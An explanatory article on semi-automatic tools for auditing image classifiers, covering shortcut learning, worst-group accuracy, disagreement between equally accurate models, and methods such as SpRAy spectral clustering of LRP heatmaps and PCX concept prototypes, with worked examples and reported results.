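# Semi-automatic tools for auditing trained models: between accuracy scores and single explanations

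## What accuracy scores and single explanations leave out

Semi-automatic auditing tools help people find out how a trained machine-learning model reaches its outputs. They go through a whole dataset and sort the model's decisions, errors or internal signals into a few groups or leads. A person, or lately an AI agent, then judges what these mean. Such tools exist for both image classifiers and large language models. They are a middle ground between two older ways of checking a model, which are scoring it on a whole set of examples and explaining its decisions one at a time.

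A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tumour" or "healthy". Training adjusts its weights until its answers mostly match the labels on a set of examples. Developers then run it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. They report its accuracy, the share of those examples it classifies correctly. Accuracy is an aggregate metric because it summarises performance over the whole test set in one number.

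### How a shortcut scores 98%

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 medical scans from one hospital, half from sick patients and half from healthy people. In 980 of them, a mark appears in the corner if the person is sick and is absent if the person is healthy. In the other 20, the reverse is true. A model that uses only the mark is 98% accurate overall but gets all 20 exceptions wrong. A second model ignores the mark, examines the tissue and errs on 3% of scans of every kind. Its accuracy is 97%, so anyone who chooses by accuracy will pick the first model. More test scans from the same hospital would not change this ranking, because the mark would match the diagnosis just as often.

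The mark is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data without being the reason for it. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

One remedy is to split the examples into four groups by diagnosis and mark, then report the lowest accuracy among them, called worst-group accuracy. For the mark reader, it is 0%.

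Real networks come close to the worked case. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a standard image network on sets of 800 images in which a shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. They kept the version that did best on a validation set of 200 more images with the same flaw, then tested it on images that included enough exceptions to the shortcut to measure performance on them.

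| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, mean of four groups | Test accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

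In the squares task, a model that used only the background would be right on two groups and wrong on the other two, for a mean accuracy of 50%. The trained network's mean was almost the same, at 51.1%. The blond classifier relied less on its shortcut, perhaps because gender is harder to detect from a face than brightness is from a background. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem in the squares task, even when broken down by group, because the network got all 16 exceptions in its training set right, evidently by memorising them.

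A cue that works 98% of the time is good as long as new data come from the same source. In the cancer task, the colour cast distinguishes two hospitals, and a network that has learned to tell them apart has learned little that would help at a third.

Worst-group accuracy exposes all of this, but only after someone has suspected the shortcut and labeled the examples by it. The validation set must also contain enough examples where the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had two images in each of the small groups, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

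### Equal accuracy, different reasons

A single explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for one input. For an image, it is usually a heatmap, whose colours show how much each part of the picture contributed to the output. For a table, it is a list of scores, one per feature. SHAP, a common method for tables, divides a prediction among the features according to how much the output changes, on average, when each one is added to the others.

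Such explanations can also differ between models, because many models can fit the same task about equally well and still work differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two equally accurate loan models, where one may reject an applicant mainly because of income and the other because of credit history. Someone who wants a particular explanation can then pick a model that produces it, without losing accuracy, a practice known as x-hacking.

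Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 copies of one network that differed only in random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to half of the test images, at least two of the copies within three points of the best accuracy predicted different classes. This is a loose measure of disagreement, because an image counts even if only one copy differs from the rest. The copies' heatmaps also differed on images for which they predicted the same class.

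In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets and compared their SHAP feature rankings, pair by pair, on inputs where all five gave the same answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one dataset, among defendants whom both a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression rated at high risk of reoffending, the boosted-tree model put most weight on prior convictions and the logistic regression put most on age.

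Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to model family, since explanations from pairs of tree-based models had a mean correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for tree-and-linear pairs. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the disagreement. In the main control experiment, boosted trees retrained with new random seeds gave perfectly matching explanations. But Bensmail (2026) notes in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that boosted trees are deterministic unless training samples the rows or columns at random. At default settings, the control therefore probably compared a model with itself. The gap between families also shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 when LIME, another explanation method, replaced SHAP, so some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method rather than the models.

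The choice of model can decide what an audit finds. Outsiders cannot freely query Amazon's product-ranking system, so the news organisation The Markup audited it by fitting a "mimic" model to listings collected from the site. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with five mimics, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.72. In The Markup's version, the most important features were Amazon's ownership of the brand and the product's reviews. A second mimic of the same type had the same accuracy, 0.69, but ranked the features differently. Amazon could use the second result to dispute the first, and the accuracy scores would not settle the dispute.

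### Reading explanations one at a time

Inspecting a few of a model's heatmaps can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the model uses a bad strategy on 2% of inputs, and a person inspects the heatmaps for 20 inputs chosen at random. The probability that none of the 20 involves the bad strategy is 0.98^20, or about 0.67.

If a model uses a strategy on a share *p* of inputs, *n* random inspections will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing the 2% strategy at least once requires 149 inspections, and a strategy used on one input in a thousand requires 2,995. These figures are for a single class and assume that the inspector recognises the strategy on sight, though one odd heatmap among 149 is easy to dismiss as noise. Common shortcuts are easier to find. In one dataset, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, which one classifier relied on instead of the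 horse. Twenty inspections would miss that shortcut only about 1% of the time.

Heatmaps that look sound do not show that a model is free of shortcuts. Delzer and Bender point out that many inputs do not contain the shortcut, and on those the model may rely on the right features. Some shortcuts also do not appear as a distinct patch. A colour cast covers the whole image, including the tissue, so a heatmap that highlights the tissue could come from a model that uses the cells or one that uses the tint.

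In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) went through heatmaps for all 20 classes of an image benchmark by hand. They missed that their network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips that software adds at the borders to make a photograph square. On aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue sky. They discovered the network's use of padding only when they used a program to group the heatmaps. They concluded that having experts read individual heatmaps is laborious and "does not scale well".

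### Why averaging does not help

If there are too many heatmaps to read, a program could average them, but the average can hide the different strategies a deep network uses. Averaging loses little for a linear model, because each feature has the same weight on every input. A deep network can use different evidence each time. Lapuschkin and colleagues show that a network recognises one ship by its wheelhouse, another by its sails and a third by its bow. The average heatmap shows none of these strategies and instead highlights the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put ships. A strategy used on 2% of the pictures would contribute only a fiftieth of the average.

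Averaging explanations over models has a similar effect. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, and varied the strength of regularization, which keeps a model's weights small. Strongly and weakly regularized models differed by 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy but ranked different genes highest. One gene, HMGCS2, made the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the data under strong regularization and in none under weak regularization. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 of these models and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 was in none of the reports. In 43 of them, the list combined the genes typical of strong and weak regularization more fully than any of the 100 individual models did.

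Those lists were still fairly close to a real model, since the best match contained 41 of the 50 genes on average. The match was much worse in a second case, where Bensmail rebuilt a published analysis of which tumours resist radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The refit nearest to the averaged list contained 23 of the list's 50 genes, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. Two refits disagreed about as much when explained on the same 40 people as when explained on different people, so the choice of patients did not cause the disagreement. Bensmail could not rule out that correlated genes substitute for one another, in which case the lists differ more than the underlying biology does.

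Apicella and colleagues suggest publishing any averaged explanation with a measure of its spread across models. This would show readers that the explanations disagree, but not which ones came from the same strategy.

### The pattern the tools share

Sorting requires a way to compare examples. An embedding represents an input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together. Some embeddings cover both images and text. The best known come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP places a photograph of a dog in snow near the words "a dog in snow", so a program can propose a description for a group of pictures by finding text that lies near them. Clustering algorithms group items that lie close together, without anyone naming the groups beforehand.

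Most of the tools follow the same five steps, though they differ in what they record.

1. **Compute a record for every example.** It may be a heatmap, an embedding, the model's error, or the full text of what a language model wrote. This step is automatic.
2. **Group or rank the records.** An algorithm does this too, but a person has chosen the measure of similarity and often the number of groups.
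3. **Show a person a few examples from each group, or from the top of the ranking.** The program selects and the person looks.
4. **Form a hypothesis.** The person guesses what the examples have in common and whether the model ought to be using it. The second half of that takes knowledge of the task: colour is a fair clue to whether a banana is ripe and a poor one to which hospital's patients have cancer.
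5. **Test it.** The person designs a check, such as removing the suspected feature from some inputs, and a computer runs it and counts how many outputs change.

Suppose a program sorts 10,000 heatmaps into ten groups and shows a person five from each, for a total of 50. If the strategy that appears in 2% of the heatmaps has its own group, the person sees five examples of it side by side. A random draw of 50 would contain one on average, and quite possibly none.

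The result depends on that "if", and therefore on the choices behind step 2. Delzer and Bender tried several network layers, ways of shrinking the records and clustering algorithms. On some datasets they reached acceptable groups only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut would have arrived at the same groups.

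## Clustering heatmaps to find a classifier's strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a tool they named Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find that the aeroplane classifier was using padding. They call the tool "semi-automated" because a program sorts the heatmaps for one class into clusters and a person then works out which strategy each cluster reflects. The program uses only the heatmaps, so the clusters can only be as informative as the method that produces the heatmaps.

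### Dividing the output among the pixels

That method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits a model's output into one score per pixel. A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the activations of the neurons below it by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. At the top is a score for each class, such as *f*(*x*) for "horse" on image *x*. LRP starts from that score and works back down until every pixel *p* has a share of it, called its relevance *R*ₚ. The shares obey a conservation rule:

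Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

The scores in a heatmap therefore sum to the output that the heatmap explains.

To keep the total constant, each neuron passes all its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the layer above, neuron *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

The sum over *j* covers every neuron that *i* feeds, and the sum over *k* covers every neuron that feeds *j*. In a simple version, *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of *i* times the weight from *i* to *j*, with negative products set to zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the first input receives 0.6 and the second 0.2.

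Other versions of the rule keep the negative contributions. Their heatmaps can then show evidence against a class as well as for it.

An older kind of heatmap uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps with LRP heatmaps on a network that plays Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. LRP put most relevance on the ball. The gradient was highest around the ball, in places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's prediction most. As training went on, the network learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks, and LRP assigned the tunnel more relevance, but the gradient heatmaps never highlighted it.

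### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy begins with the heatmaps for all images of one class and shrinks them to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance within each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.

The program then measures how similar the heatmaps are. For each one it finds the *k* nearest others, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, or about six for a class of 500. The similarity *w*ᵢⱼ between heatmaps *i* and *j* is 1 if either is among the other's *k* nearest, and 0 if not. These values form a matrix *W*, which describes a graph where each heatmap is a point and links join those with a similarity of 1.

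To find groups in the graph, the program computes its Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. Here *D* is a matrix with each heatmap's degree, the sum of its similarities to the others, on the diagonal. The reason for this step is easier to see if one gives every heatmap *i* a number *v*ᵢ. The Laplacian then defines a penalty for giving different numbers to similar heatmaps:

*v*ᵀ*Lv* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)², summed over all pairs

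Each eigenvector of *L* is a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, with the lowest penalty of any such list at right angles to the earlier eigenvectors. Its eigenvalue is that penalty. Giving every heatmap the same number has no penalty, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the heatmaps fall into two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number without a penalty, so a second eigenvalue is also 0. In general, *L* has as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate groups.

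Real groups usually have some links between them, so their eigenvalues are close to zero rather than exactly zero. These are followed by a jump to larger eigenvalues, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is an estimate of the number of clusters. SpRAy uses a normalised Laplacian, which divides each link by the square root of the product of the two degrees. This makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images.

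In a small example with four heatmaps, A and B both highlight a horse, and C and D both highlight a tag in the corner. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, ignoring self-similarity. Every heatmap has a degree of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The normalised Laplacian has 1 on the diagonal, −1/1.2 within pairs and −0.1/1.2 across pairs. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The largest gap is between the second and third eigenvalues, so there are two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.33 separates the pairs by giving A and B one value and C and D its negative.

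The answer changes if the pairs become more alike:

| Similarity across pairs | Eigenvalues | Largest gap | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | After the second | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.33, 1.83, 1.83 | After the second | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | After the first | 1 |

In this example the switch happens at a similarity of one third. Above that, the eigengap no longer reveals the two strategies, although the heatmaps within each pair are still identical.

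Once the number of clusters is set, a standard clustering algorithm uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a cluster. The person then looks at heatmaps from each cluster next to the original images. A method such as t-SNE helps by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions, with similar ones close together.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The first model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in several regions of the image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The second was a deep network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The two were almost equally good on horses, with average precision (a score for ranking horse photographs above the rest) of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

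The eigenvalues for "horse" differed much more. For the deep network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. For the Fisher vector classifier, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth. The same analysis of the photographs themselves also found one cluster, so the extra groups came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs.

The heatmaps formed four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two centred on the source tag, a small copyright mark from an online collection of horse pictures. One contained portrait photographs and the other landscape ones. The tag probably covers different grid cells in the two formats, so a single shortcut produced two clusters.

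The tag had gone unnoticed in a popular benchmark for almost a decade, but the researchers already knew about it from reading individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. To confirm that the tag mattered, they edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

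The effect of hurdles was harder to interpret. Both models did better on horse photographs with hurdles, but not necessarily because both relied on the hurdles. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Photographers often take jumping horses from the front, so hurdles tend to come with a particular pose. Comparing accuracy with and without a feature cannot separate its effect from that of other features that accompany it, whereas heatmaps can at least show which parts of the image contributed to the classification.

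With 20 classes and two models to examine, the researchers decided where to look by ranking the classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue, since a low value means that some heatmaps have few links to the rest. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second. In the boat heatmaps, the relevance was on water in the lower part of the picture, and boats that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". When the researchers tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier labelled it an aeroplane.

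For the deep network, "aeroplane" stood out because of large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, the heatmaps showed strong relevance along the top and bottom edges, where the software had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels.

The researchers tested the effect of the original method by making the pictures square in other ways. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, with strips of random noise lowering it most and plain sky-blue strips least. For photographs of other things, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirrored edges and cropping reduced it. The increase was larger for landscape photographs, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for portrait ones, which need them at the sides. This matches where relevance appeared in the heatmaps.

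The padding was only part of how the network recognised planes. When the researchers compared the relevance inside and outside the boxes marking each object, they found that the network depended little on an aeroplane's surroundings. It could still raise false alarms on images of empty sky.

SpRAy needs only heatmaps from a model, so it can analyze more than photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied it to 931 moments from a game of Breakout. The heatmaps formed two or three clusters that matched phases of play, including one for the early game and another for when the ball was above the wall. Clustering the game frames themselves produced many more small groups.

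### Choosing among a thousand classes

A person can inspect the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to datasets of that size in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

Anders and colleagues first tried a simpler detector that searches for outliers in a network's activations. It was designed to find backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in the training data. They put a small grey patch in 10% of the images in a training set and relabelled those images "airplane". The detector identified them perfectly. They then made a second version of the training set with the patch in 25% of the genuine aeroplane images, as a natural shortcut would appear. This time the detector did no better than chance, because an aeroplane with a patch still looks much like other aeroplanes and doesn't stand out as a relabelled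 truck does. The experiment did not include SpRAy, so it shows only that this simpler method fails on shortcuts.

The first *q* eigenvectors, written side by side as columns, form a table called the spectral embedding, in which each row holds *q* numbers for one heatmap. The 2019 version drew its two-dimensional maps from the similarity matrix, but the extension by Anders and colleagues drew them from the embedding. The cluster labels also come from the embedding, so the groups visible on the map correspond closely to the labels.

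A program can also use the embedding to choose which classes a person should inspect first. For a given clustering, it uses Fisher discriminant analysis to find the directions in which the clusters separate best, and measures how far apart the cluster centres are compared with the spread inside each cluster. It repeats this for several clusterings of the same class, for instance with different numbers of clusters, and averages the results into a separability score, τ. A high τ means that some heatmaps form distinct groups, which may reflect a shortcut.

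The researchers tested the score on handwritten digits. They made ten training sets, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured and everything else white. After training a network on each set, they coloured every validation image to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the coloured one. Six of the ten digits had a high τ. For five of those six, accuracy fell from 98% to 99% on clean images to below 30% on coloured ones, so these networks had clearly learned the shortcut. The network for the sixth, the digit 1, was confused comparatively little. The opposite error occurred with the digit 8, where τ was close to zero although the network often took coloured digits for 8s.

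For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues computed τ for all 1,000 classes of VGG-16, a widely used network. They then judged by eye whether there was a likely shortcut in each of the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a shortcut. In the other two sets, the order of the scores was almost uninformative, and even the lowest 20 included a few suspected shortcuts. τ is therefore useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but not for ruling classes out. The people who judged the classes had also devised the score, which weakens the check.

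The clusters led to several suspicious features:

- **Laptop:** many near-copies of one picture, with the same computer drawn from the same angle and different patterns on its lid. This class had a strikingly high score.
- **Garbage truck:** a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- **Carton:** Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and a second watermark in the corner, which also appears in other classes.
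- **Mountain bike:** a grey border with a watermark.
- **Stole (a kind of shawl):** the heads of the mannequins that wear it.

Relevance passes through every layer on its way to the pixels, so a program can also cluster the scores at an intermediate layer. Anders and colleagues found that simple features such as the grey border separated best at the pixels, while "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer. The two most distinct clusters there contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third, which showed bare male torsos, looked like a shortcut, so a person who checked only the top cluster would have missed it. The best layer depends on the shortcut, so nobody knows which layer to use before finding the shortcut.

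### A test with known shortcuts

In most of these cases nobody had a complete list of the images that contained a shortcut, so the researchers could not count how many images SpRAy had grouped correctly. Delzer and Bender could, because they knew the shortcut label of every image. They wanted to know whether SpRAy could supply these labels, which four of the five correction methods in their study need.

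Four of their datasets are the squares, smiling, blond and cancer tasks described earlier, with 1,000 images each. Each comes in a symmetric and an asymmetric version. The earlier figures are for the symmetric version, in which each class has 490 images that follow the shortcut and 10 that break it. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 250 to 250 and the other 490 to 10. The fifth dataset, Follicles, consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell whether a follicle has started to grow, and the natural shortcut is its size. The smallest group in this dataset has 117 images.

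For each network, the table shows how strongly it relied on its shortcut and how well SpRAy's groups matched the true ones. The last column gives the share of correct members in the least accurate group.

| Dataset and shortcut | Version | Validation accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Least accurate SpRAy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Symmetric | 97.5% | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| | Asymmetric | 92.0% | 12.0% | 98.4% |
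| CelebA Smiling (watermark opacity) | Symmetric | 94.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| | Asymmetric | 77.5% | 1.0% | No usable groups |
| CelebA Blond (gender) | Symmetric | 92.0% | 38.2% | No usable groups |
| | Asymmetric | 89.0% | 40.6% | No usable groups |
| Camelyon17 (hospital's colour cast) | Symmetric | 99.0% | 9.2% | 72.7%, one class only |
| | Asymmetric | 88.5% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Follicles (size) | Natural | 89.3% | 48.1% | 63.4% |

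Only three of the 1,000 images in the Squares version had the wrong label. The 81.8% comes from a group of 11 images, of which nine were correct.

The 20% for CelebA Smiling comes from a group of 30 images that should have held the 10 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. It held six of them and 24 other images. Such labels are of little use for correcting a model. The group is more useful as a lead for a person, because bold watermarks appeared on a fifth of its images but only 2% of the whole class. Someone who looked at five images from the group would see one bold watermark on average, but would still have to notice that it was unusual.

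SpRAy did not work best where the network relied most on the shortcut. The network for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling misclassified 99% of the images in its worst group, yet Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable groups from its heatmaps. They think the nature of the shortcut matters more. Background brightness is simple and fills most of the picture, while gender is a combination of many cues, such as hair, make-up and the shape of the chin. The watermark in CelebA Smiling is small and appears in every image, varying only in opacity. The tag on the horse photographs was either present or absent, which may be why it was easier to find.

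Delzer and Bender also blame the small groups. With the 2019 setting of about six neighbours per heatmap, ten images can form their own group only if they resemble one another more than they resemble the other 490, and ten varied faces may not. But group size cannot be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, one class had 250 images from each hospital, yet only about two thirds of SpRAy's labels for that class were right, when guessing would have got half, whereas the equally balanced class in Squares had almost no errors.

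Of the four clustering algorithms, only DBSCAN ever matched the true groups well enough to use, and it did so only occasionally. Delzer and Bender therefore plotted the spectral embeddings in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. But UMAP, one of the plotting methods, tended to split a large group into several pieces, and someone who did not know how many strategies to expect could mistake these for separate strategies.

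The choice of network layer had the largest effect on label quality. A middle layer worked best for Squares, while most of the other datasets needed one of the last two. How readable the heatmaps were did not predict how well they clustered. The CelebA face heatmaps were easy to read but often gave poor clusters, while the less clear Squares heatmaps gave excellent ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that heatmaps need to be consistent within a group and distinct between groups, but need not be readable to people.

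Some clusters formed around unplanned features. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all happened to belong to one class. SpRAy grouped those images instead of separating the hospitals by colour. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour rather than gender. Delzer and Bender count these clusters as failures because the aim was to label a particular shortcut. An auditor who did not know the shortcut might see them as leads, since either feature could be another shortcut. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background, and did not test whether the networks' accuracy depended on them.

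## Grouping decisions by concept and checking a model's neurons

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it matches two decisions only if their evidence lies in the same part of the picture. That is probably why the tag on the horse photographs ended up in two clusters. Heatmaps also cannot separate cues in the same place, such as a lemon's colour and the texture of its peel. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that heatmaps show where the important features are, but people also need to know what they are.

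A program can reduce both problems by recording which of the network's internal features contributed to a decision, whatever their position in the image.

### One number per neuron

A convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, applies each of its neurons at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to fur therefore has a grid of activations, with high values wherever there is fur. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives every cell of that grid a share of the output. Adding up the shares of neuron *i* over all positions *p* leaves one number:

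*ν*ᵢ = Σₚ *R*ᵢₚ

The numbers for all the neurons in a layer form the decision's concept relevance vector. Like the scores in a heatmap, its entries add up to roughly the output they explain.

Suppose that in each of two photographs, a tag contributes 3 units of relevance to a classifier's decision and a horse contributes 1. The horse is in the middle of both photographs, but the tag is on the left in one and on the right in the other. From left to right, the heatmaps are (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is only 0.1. If one neuron responds to tags and another to horses, the concept relevance vector is (3, 1) for both photographs, and the similarity is 1.

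A program could sum activations in the same way, but activations reflect what is in the picture, whether or not the model uses it. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on grass, the grass may account for much of the activations without affecting the classification.

### Prototypes and unusual decisions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used these vectors to build a tool called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For each class, the program computes the vector of every training image and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as a few overlapping clouds:

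*p*(*ν*) = Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ · *N*(*ν*; *μ*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ)

Here *p*(*ν*) is the probability density at vector *ν*, and *N* is the bell-shaped normal distribution in many dimensions. Cloud *j* has a weight *λ*ⱼ, a centre *μ*ⱼ and a covariance matrix *C*ⱼ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. PCX treats each cloud as a strategy. The centre rarely matches a real image, so PCX shows the person the closest training image to illustrate the prototype.

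When the model makes a new decision, the program computes log *p*(*ν*) for the predicted class and flags the decision as unusual if the value is low. It then subtracts the centre of the nearest cloud from the new vector. Positive entries in the result belong to neurons that contributed more than usual, and negative entries to those that contributed less. In one example, a flamingo picture had a slightly low likelihood because water contributed more than usual and the colour red less.

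How unusual a decision is depends on the spread of the cloud as well as the distance from its centre. If a cloud has its centre at (5, 2) and independent entries with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, a decision at (7, 2) is twice as far from the centre as one at (5, 3). But only the second is unusual, because it is five standard deviations away and the first is one. The log-likelihood is 12.5 below its value at the centre for the second decision and 0.5 below for the first.

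Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance separates decisions better than activations do. They took ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted eight clouds and assigned new decisions to them. The program assigned 56% to 71% of decisions correctly using LRP relevance, depending on the network, and 25% to 42% using activations, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The test checked assignments against the classes, so it does not establish that clouds within a single class match real strategies.

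Many of the prototypes revealed faults in ImageNet's training data. The class "tiger cat" had a prototype showing tigers, and "passenger car" had one showing buses. Some classes had so many low-resolution pictures that the networks used blur as evidence of milk cans or ties. Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves or lynxes behind fences.

The "carton" class shows why someone has to examine the prototypes before relying on the likelihood. Its prototype's most characteristic feature was the Chinese-character watermark that Anders and colleagues had already found with SpRAy. A decision based on the watermark is therefore typical of the class, and PCX would not flag it. Cartons with cats inside did stand out as a cluster of outliers, in which the model used cat features as evidence for "carton". They got their own prototype when the researchers increased the number of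 clouds.

A low likelihood can also show that an image belongs to no class the model knows. Dreyer and colleagues trained three networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and showed them scenes, textures and ImageNet photographs without birds. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen bird photograph. Guessing gives 50%. The table averages the results over four sets of unfamiliar images.

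| Method and what it measures | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP: probability of the top class | 91.2% | 93.8% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Energy: combined size of all class scores | 95.4% | 96.0% | 70.8% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis: distance of activations from class centres | 69.7% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| PCX: distance to the nearest prototype | 96.9% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
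| PCX: likelihood under the mixture | 98.3% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 98.0% |

Energy's low mean comes from one network, and on the other two it was within three points of PCX. Energy was also slightly better than PCX on average for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10. The stronger argument for PCX is that a person can see which neurons caused the score, even when the score is wrong. For example, one blurry indoor scene passed as a normal "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to associate blur with that class.

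The user of PCX has to choose the number of clouds. More clouds give a finer division and better detection of outliers, but the prototypes change more when the program refits them on other samples of the data. Small classes also make fitting difficult. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 neurons, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images.

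### Floods seen from drones

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to networks that outline or locate things. Both experiments use drone photographs of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley, though the paper also discusses wildfires. One network marks flooded areas and the other draws boxes around cars. The program computes a concept relevance vector for each outlined area or box, then fits the mixture as before.

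For the car detector, the four clouds corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group contained 11% of the training examples, and its centre pointed almost directly away from the average for all cars (cosine similarity −0.98). Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group. They set the number of clouds to four themselves, yet they conclude that the model had developed four strategies. Their vectors came from the first block of the network, where neurons tend to respond to simple features, which may be why three of the groups differ mainly in colour.

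In one validation picture, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection because a neuron for the side windows of white vehicles had contributed more than usual. Such alarms would be valuable because the detector makes many mistakes. Its F1 score for cars was 0.571, where 1 would mean no missed cars and no false detections. But this is a single case, and Heydari and colleagues did not count how many false detections PCX catches or how many correct ones it flags.

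They did test the relevance scores more widely, by deleting neurons from the networks in order of relevance and measuring how much the output changed. Ordering by LRP worked well, while ordering by activation was only slightly better than random.

### Which strategies lead to errors

PCX can identify unusual decisions, but an unusual decision may be correct. Fel and colleagues designed a map of a class that also shows how often the model is right when it uses each strategy.

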